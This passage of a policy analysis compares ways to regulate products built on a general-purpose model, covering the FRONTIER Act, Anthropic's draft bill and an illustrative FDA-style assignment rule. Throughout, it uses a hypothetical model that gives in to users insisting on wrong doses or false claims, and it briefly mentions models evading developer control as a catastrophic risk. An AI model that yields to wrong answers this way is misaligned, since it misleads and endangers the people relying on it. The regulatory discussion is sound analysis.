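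Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took up part of this idea in September 2025. Their bill would place a testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers whose systems exceed a computing threshold would have to submit their most powerful models for testing before offering them on the market. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) adds that some of the tests would be classified.

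A check before release lets a regulator act while its bargaining power is greatest. AI Now found that the FDA has much less influence over a company once its product is on sale. A central regulator could ask the provider to show how often its model accepts a wrong answer when a user insists on it, and could delay the release until the provider lowered that rate. This single correction would benefit all three products.

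But the regulator would need to decide how much agreement is too much. A model that gives in once in 100 conversations might be tolerable as a writing assistant and dangerous in a hospital. Coglianese and Crum make a similar point about a restaurant, where a model that only takes orders seems harmless but could endanger a customer who asks it about allergens. Someone would still have to test an approved model in each risky product.

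AI Now doubted that anyone could list a base model's possible harms in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would test for the most severe risks with evaluation methods that did not yet exist. This objection is strong against making every release depend on a complete set of tests, but weaker against testing for over-agreeable behaviour, which researchers can measure by having a simulated user insist on wrong answers.

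Cost is another concern. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that expensive approval could reduce the number of developers and so favour large companies. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics quoted by AI Now, warned that licensing would lead to technological stagnation. How much licensing delayed models would depend on whether the regulator had enough staff to review them quickly.

### Separate duties for the model and the product

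In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended that regulators approve foundation models before release and that existing sector agencies approve their use in high-risk areas. The recommendation drew on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who helped write the report, explained the reasoning to Hendrix (2023) in *An FDA for AI?*. Dunlop thought sector regulators already had the expertise to judge applications, but a central body was needed because nobody had established what counted as safe for a foundation model. Stein did not think it would have to match the FDA's staff of 18,000, because sector regulators would keep much of the work.

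The EU's AI Act also separates the model from the product, although it does not require providers to get a model approved before release.

This design gives each company duties it can carry out. The model provider can test for over-agreeable behaviour across many subjects, and the medical-software company can test doses. Williams and colleagues explain why rules for the provider alone would not be enough. If the provider's safeguards failed after another company modified the model, the regulator might have no direct way to intervene. Such rules could also push providers to restrict harmless modifications. Williams and colleagues would start with duties on providers and add narrow ones for companies that modify models if necessary.

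A fault can come from the model and the product together, which makes responsibility hard to divide. Suppose the model accepts a wrong dose in 2% of tests, which is within the limit its regulator has set. The medical-software company then instructs it to be supportive and not to lecture doctors, and the figure rises to 9%. The provider has met its duty, and the company can say it did not change the weights. To prevent this, the law would have to make the company responsible for the 9%, whatever the cause. The product's regulator would then judge the whole product, and the model's regulator would make sure the company started with a sound model and accurate information about it.

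### What the bills in Congress would do about embedded models

The main AI bill in Congress would create a limited version of this division. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill would give the Commerce Department authority over catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules and license the organisations that assess developers.

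The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure that triggers extra duties in the EU. Developers' duties grow with their size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a covered model | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly audit |
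| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

The bill covers models inside other companies' products, because a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others, including for "combination with other software". A provider would therefore be deploying its model when it supplied it to the dose software's maker, and would have to publish its report by then. The report would state the model's intended uses, any restrictions and the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but would not have to include anything about doses.

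A risk is catastrophic under the bill only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also help someone make or release certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. The bill excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

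An over-agreeable model would almost certainly fall outside this definition. If it contributed to one serious overdose in each of 60 hospitals in the same month, more than 50 patients would be hurt, but in separate incidents, none of which would involve a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. The false income claims that the credit assistant accepts and the toy's advice about matches would not qualify either.

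The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. No other federal official could restrict a model on that ground, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The FDA could still act against the dose software because of wrong doses, which would be a different ground.

The bill treats state law in a similar way. States could still regulate how companies use AI and protect children from it, so New York's ban on chatbot toys would probably survive. But they could not impose new duties on AI developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The sponsors say they are aiming at state laws on frontier safety, but the wording is not limited to catastrophes. A court might decide that it bars a state from requiring model providers to report a pattern of overdoses. Congress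 should narrow the wording, because no federal law requires those reports.

Anthropic circulated a different bill, which Politico published in October. It also puts the Commerce Department in charge, but officials would need a federal court's approval to block a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Officials therefore could not use the bill to block a model over a wrong dose.

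Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves and compete to offer the least demanding audit. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' own security. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

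The dispute matters a great deal for weapons and cyberattacks, but the choice between the bills makes little difference for the three products, because both bills leave ordinary faults in a model to the product's regulator.

### An office that rules on disputed cases

The FDA's Office of Combination Products is the obvious precedent for an office that assigns AI products to regulators. The FRONTIER Act would not create such an office. An office like this could tell a company with an unusual product early on which regulator to talk to, and publish its reasons.

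Congress would have to make the office's decisions binding on separate agencies. Even then, the office could choose only among regulators that already had the necessary powers. If it assigned the toy's conversation to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the commission could reply that it does not regulate content. The FDA's office rarely faces this problem because all of the agency's centers can use the same powers.

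An assigning office would be most useful for products that two regulators claim. It could show that no regulator claims the toy, but it could not solve that problem.

### Existing regulators act alone

The White House recommended this approach to Congress in March 2026, when it opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and favored relying on agencies that already know each industry. The FRONTIER Act partly departs from this approach by giving rulemaking powers to a new official, though within an existing department.

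The British government made the same choice in a March 2023 white paper. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. It did not create an AI regulator or, at first, give the existing ones a legal duty to follow the principles. Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with the dose software and financial regulators deal with the credit assistant.

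Britain has specialists who test models, at what is now the AI Security Institute. But Dunlop pointed out in 2023 that the institute had to look for risks itself, whereas the FDA makes a company prove its product is safe. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the government was expected to introduce duties for developers of the most powerful models. No such law was in force by December 2026.

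This approach is faster because the FDA can demand evidence about the dose software now, while a new agency would spend its first years hiring staff and writing rules. Coglianese and Crum support part of the case for it, arguing that no single law or regulator can deal with technology that has so many uses, and that experienced agencies should contribute what they know.

But they do not conclude that product rules are enough, and they recommend management-based regulation, which requires a company to write a plan for finding and controlling the risks of its own technology, follow it, and keep improving it. Regulators or outside auditors check the plan and how well the company carries it out. This suits a general-purpose model because the regulator doesn't have to predict every fault. For example, a provider might find over-agreeable behaviour in its own tests and have to deal with it.

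Regulators of medical devices, banks or toys usually cannot impose that duty on model providers, so relying only on existing regulators is the weakest of the five designs for handling faults in the model itself. The design is adequate for faults that appear in only one product, as long as that product has a regulator.

The table compares the five designs in the United States, assuming that each leaves existing powers over products in place.

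| Design | Who examines the three products? | Who deals with the over-agreeable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Product regulator leads and consults AI experts | The FDA, bank regulators and, for physical dangers, the toy regulator | Each regulator, for its own product only |
| Central regulator approves models | The same regulators, without new help | The central regulator, if its tests cover the fault |
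| Separate duties for model and product | The same regulators, with information from the model's regulator | The model's regulator, if the provider's duties cover the fault |
| Office assigns disputed cases | Whichever regulator the office names | Nobody, unless the law lets the office assign models too |
| Existing regulators act alone | The same regulators, within their present powers | Nobody |

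### An illustrative assignment rule

The following rule adapts the FDA's two-stage test to products that contain a general-purpose model. It is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

1. **Main purpose.** The regulator responsible for the product's main intended purpose leads, as long as it has the legal power to examine the most serious risks from the product's AI.
2. **Precedent, then expertise.** If the first stage does not produce exactly one regulator, the one that already leads on similar products takes the case. If there is none, the lead goes to the regulator with the most expertise on the product's most significant safety questions. It too must have the power to examine them.

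As at the FDA, the lead regulator could consult other regulators, and the choice of lead would not change the legal requirements. The condition about legal power is new; the FDA did not need it because each of its centers can review a whole combination product with help from the others.

**The dose software** goes to the FDA at the first stage if it is a medical device. The company would have one contact, who could ask AI specialists about the model.

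A version that only lists several suitable doses may fall under the exclusion for decision-support software, and the FDA would then lack the power to lead. The second stage does not help, because the FDA is still the regulator with the most expertise. A small change in what the doctor sees could therefore leave similar software without a lead regulator.

**The credit assistant** clearly belongs with bank regulators, but the first stage does not determine which one. Its vendor may sell to banks that answer to three different federal agencies. At the second stage, the agency that already leads on similar lending tools would take responsibility for it. This should work reasonably well, because the three agencies have similar powers.

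Relying on a lead bank regulator works less well if the vendor also sells to credit unions, whose federal regulator cannot examine suppliers. The lead regulator could share what it learned, but credit unions would depend on an agency that has no responsibility for them.

**The toy** is for play, which points to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The rule then requires someone to decide which of the toy's risks is most serious. The commission can probably lead if that risk is the advice about matches, but not if it is sexual or distressing conversation.

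The second stage would point to the Federal Trade Commission for such conversation, but that commission, which has expertise in misleading claims, cannot require tests before sale. No regulator meets the condition for that risk, and splitting the toy's risks between two commissions would defeat the purpose of having one lead regulator.

| Product | Lead under the rule | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
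| Dose software | FDA | If the software is excluded from the definition of a device |
| Credit assistant | One of the three federal bank regulators | If the users are credit unions |
| Talking toy | Consumer Product Safety Commission, for physical dangers | For conversation that distresses a child but causes no physical injury |

If the first stage had no condition about legal power, the toy would have a named lead for everything, but that lead could not act on half of the problem. It seems better for the rule to fail openly, so that legislators can see which power is missing.

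### The fault that all three products share

Even if the rule works and a capable lead regulator makes each of the three products safer, the model's tendency to agree too readily remains. It also affects a homework tutor that is built on the model and has no product regulator.

The rule cannot assign the model itself to a regulator. The first stage fails because a general-purpose model has no main purpose. At the second stage, the Commerce Department may have the best claim to expertise, but it has no general power to make a provider correct a fault of this kind. In the EU, the AI Office would at least be the right place to send the evidence.

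A third stage could require each lead to report suspected model faults to one office, which would look for similar reports from other industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea some support. It recommends a system for reporting harm from AI in use, and says existing regulators might be able to deal with many of the problems this system reveals. Comparing the reported harms with those regulators' powers would also show where new authority is needed.

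The Under Secretary's office that the FRONTIER Act proposes could take on this work. It would already keep a register of large developers and receive reports of critical safety incidents, including from members of the public. Congress would have to extend that reporting to serious injuries short of a catastrophe, and require the FDA and other agencies to send the office their findings.

Product makers would have a reason to blame the model for their own mistakes. The office could check such claims by running the failed cases on the model without the maker's prompt and data, and then in other products that use the same model. If the dose software, the credit assistant and the toy all gave in when a user insisted, the provider would struggle to blame three unrelated companies.

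Knowing about the fault would not be enough to get it corrected. The FRONTIER Act already contains a suitable duty, a form of management-based regulation that requires large developers to have risk plans and undergo an outside audit every year. But the plans cover only catastrophic risks. If Congress extended them to serious faults that recur across products, the provider would have to look for over-agreeable behaviour, tell its customers about it and show an auditor what it had done.

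This would cost less than approving every model before release, and the FDA could continue to judge doses. But it would protect people more slowly, since some faults would be discovered only after several products had failed. For a model that could cause a catastrophe in a single incident, waiting for a pattern of failures would be unacceptable, and the case for testing before release is much stronger.
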